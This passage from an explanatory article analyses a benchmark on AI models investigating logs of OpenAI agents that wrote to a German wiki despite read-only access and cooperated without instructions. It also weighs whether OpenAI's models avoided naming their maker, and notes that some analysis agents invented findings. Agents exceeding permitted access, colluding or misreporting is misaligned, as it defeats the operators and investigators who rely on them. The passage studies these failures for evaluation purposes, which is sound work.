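The right choice also depends on who will read the report. The wiki's owner would want to know which pages the agents had damaged and whether any attack had worked. OpenAI's security staff would want to know how agents with read-only access had managed to write to the web. For AI safety researchers, the main finding might be that agents cooperated without instructions to do so. Three accurate reports based on the same logs could therefore start with different facts. The models were told who their readers were, so the benchmark partly tested whether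 they knew what those readers would find important.

### Naming the company

Six of the 38 findings concern where the agents came from and how OpenAI responded. OpenAI's models covered these six much less well than other companies' models did. They often recognised that a group of AI agents had written the messages, but didn't suggest that the agents might be part of an AI company's internal work. Weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, did raise this possibility.

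OpenAI's models may have been protecting OpenAI. To test this, the developers made a second version of the logs, changing "OpenAI" and "GPT" to "Anthropic" and "Claude" and replacing the Microsoft internet addresses with Amazon cloud addresses. A model that was protecting OpenAI should name OpenAI less readily than other models do when the evidence points to it, but name Anthropic about as readily as they do.

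On average, the OpenAI models did about as badly at naming the company in the altered logs as in the originals, and the developers found no statistically significant bias towards a model's own maker. Sol did cover more of these findings when the evidence pointed to Anthropic (24%) than when it pointed to OpenAI (15%), a difference of about half a finding out of six per report.

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's models need stronger evidence before they mention an uncertain claim. Anyone can put "OpenAI" in a username, and many companies rent servers from Microsoft. In a discussion of the results, the developers put the chance of a deliberate cover-up at about 5%.

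The experiment doesn't rule out loyalty either, because three runs per setting could easily miss a small effect. One reader also suggested that Astra might recognise its own writing style despite the changed names. The developers think this unlikely, because Astra mostly didn't seem to suspect OpenAI when the logs were full of references to Anthropic. They considered having another model rewrite every message in a different style, but decided it would be expensive and hard to do well. Another option is to add messages that make the agents' origin much more obvious. If OpenAI's models still didn't name OpenAI, but named Anthropic in an equally obvious case, caution wouldn't explain the difference well.

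Whatever the cause, the omission would matter in a real investigation. A cautious investigator can say that the evidence points to OpenAI and explain why it isn't conclusive, so that readers can weigh it or look for more. If the report never mentions the possibility, readers may not think to check it. Having models from several companies read the same logs would be a fairly cheap precaution.

### How far to trust the scores

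The developers checked Fable 5.1's ratings of individual findings by scoring a report themselves. Their scores were within 0.1 of Fable's in 26 of 30 cases. But they saw Fable's ratings first and adjusted the ones they disagreed with, so the true rate of agreement is probably lower.

The rescaling also doubles small errors in ratings above 0.5, so a judge that rates a finding 0.8 instead of 0.7 raises the credit from 0.4 to 0.6. Random errors would mostly cancel out over 38 findings, but a consistent bias toward one style of writing would not.

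The check on the summaries was better. The developers graded 36 summaries before seeing the judge's ratings. When their grades for two summaries differed by at least 0.2, Fable preferred the one they had graded higher 91% of the time. The check excluded pairs with closer grades, which are harder to rank.

The scoring also treats one human report as the list of right answers, so a model gets no credit for a true and important discovery that the researchers missed. The coverage score, as the developers describe it, deducts nothing for false claims, and there is no matching measure of precision. A report with 20 correct findings and ten invented ones could get the same coverage as one with only the 20 correct ones. This is a serious gap because some of the analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation made things up.

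Some of the human findings are also debatable. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after the visits from OpenAI's addresses, which the researchers took as evidence that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. But noze dates the visits to 26 June, four days after the main activity stopped. OpenAI may well have stopped the agents before its staff looked at the wiki, or the run may have ended on its own. A careful model could lose credit for declining to choose between these explanations.

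The 51.5% score is also hard to judge because no second group of people analysed the same logs under the same conditions. The original researchers had more than two hours, and another team would probably have emphasised some different facts. The models would look impressive if a skilled person scored 60% in two hours, but not if that person scored 90%.

### Narrower questions and other incidents

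Models might do much better if someone told them what to look for. The developers expect that models would do well at judging whether each claim in the human report is true, and that models are already good at collecting evidence once they broadly understand the incident. The developers didn't test either prediction.

A fair test would have to include false claims. All 38 findings are supposed to be true, so a model that always answered "true" would get a perfect score without opening the logs. The false claims would also need to be believable. For example, a claim might name the right event but the wrong date, or treat an agent's report of a successful attack as proof that the attack worked. The second kind would be especially useful because GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the agents' point of view in the Hugging Face records.

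MessageBoardAuditBench covers only one incident, so a model could do well partly because this kind of incident suits it. Research on ordinary computer security has used more cases. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) used 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents to study whether models can write the final summary of an investigation, alone or with a person's help. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations are keen to use models to analyse security incidents but lack rigorous benchmarks for choosing which model to use.

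Using several incidents would also keep the benchmark useful for longer. Both the human report and the benchmark are public, so future models may learn the answers in training. A high score would then be weak evidence that they investigate well.

### Evidence outside the logs

The models received all the evidence at the start and could not ask for more. One reader pointed out that this tests whether a model can reconstruct an incident, which is only part of investigating it. The Hugging Face investigators at OpenAI had to notice that most of the attack was missing from their transcripts before they could get the rest. The developers agree that their benchmark leaves out such skills. They guess, from their experience with coding agents, that models aren't very good at asking for more information.

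The wiki logs were similarly incomplete. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had reached 12 more websites. Byrd told the magazine that the new findings point to activity before and after the period his team had studied. A model could have scored 100% on the benchmark without detecting any of this activity.

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, suspected that the published logs were incomplete. Within hours of the human report's publication, he gave the released data to his own AI agent and found sites that the report had missed, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The benchmark's models had no web access, so they couldn't have followed up the same suspicion.
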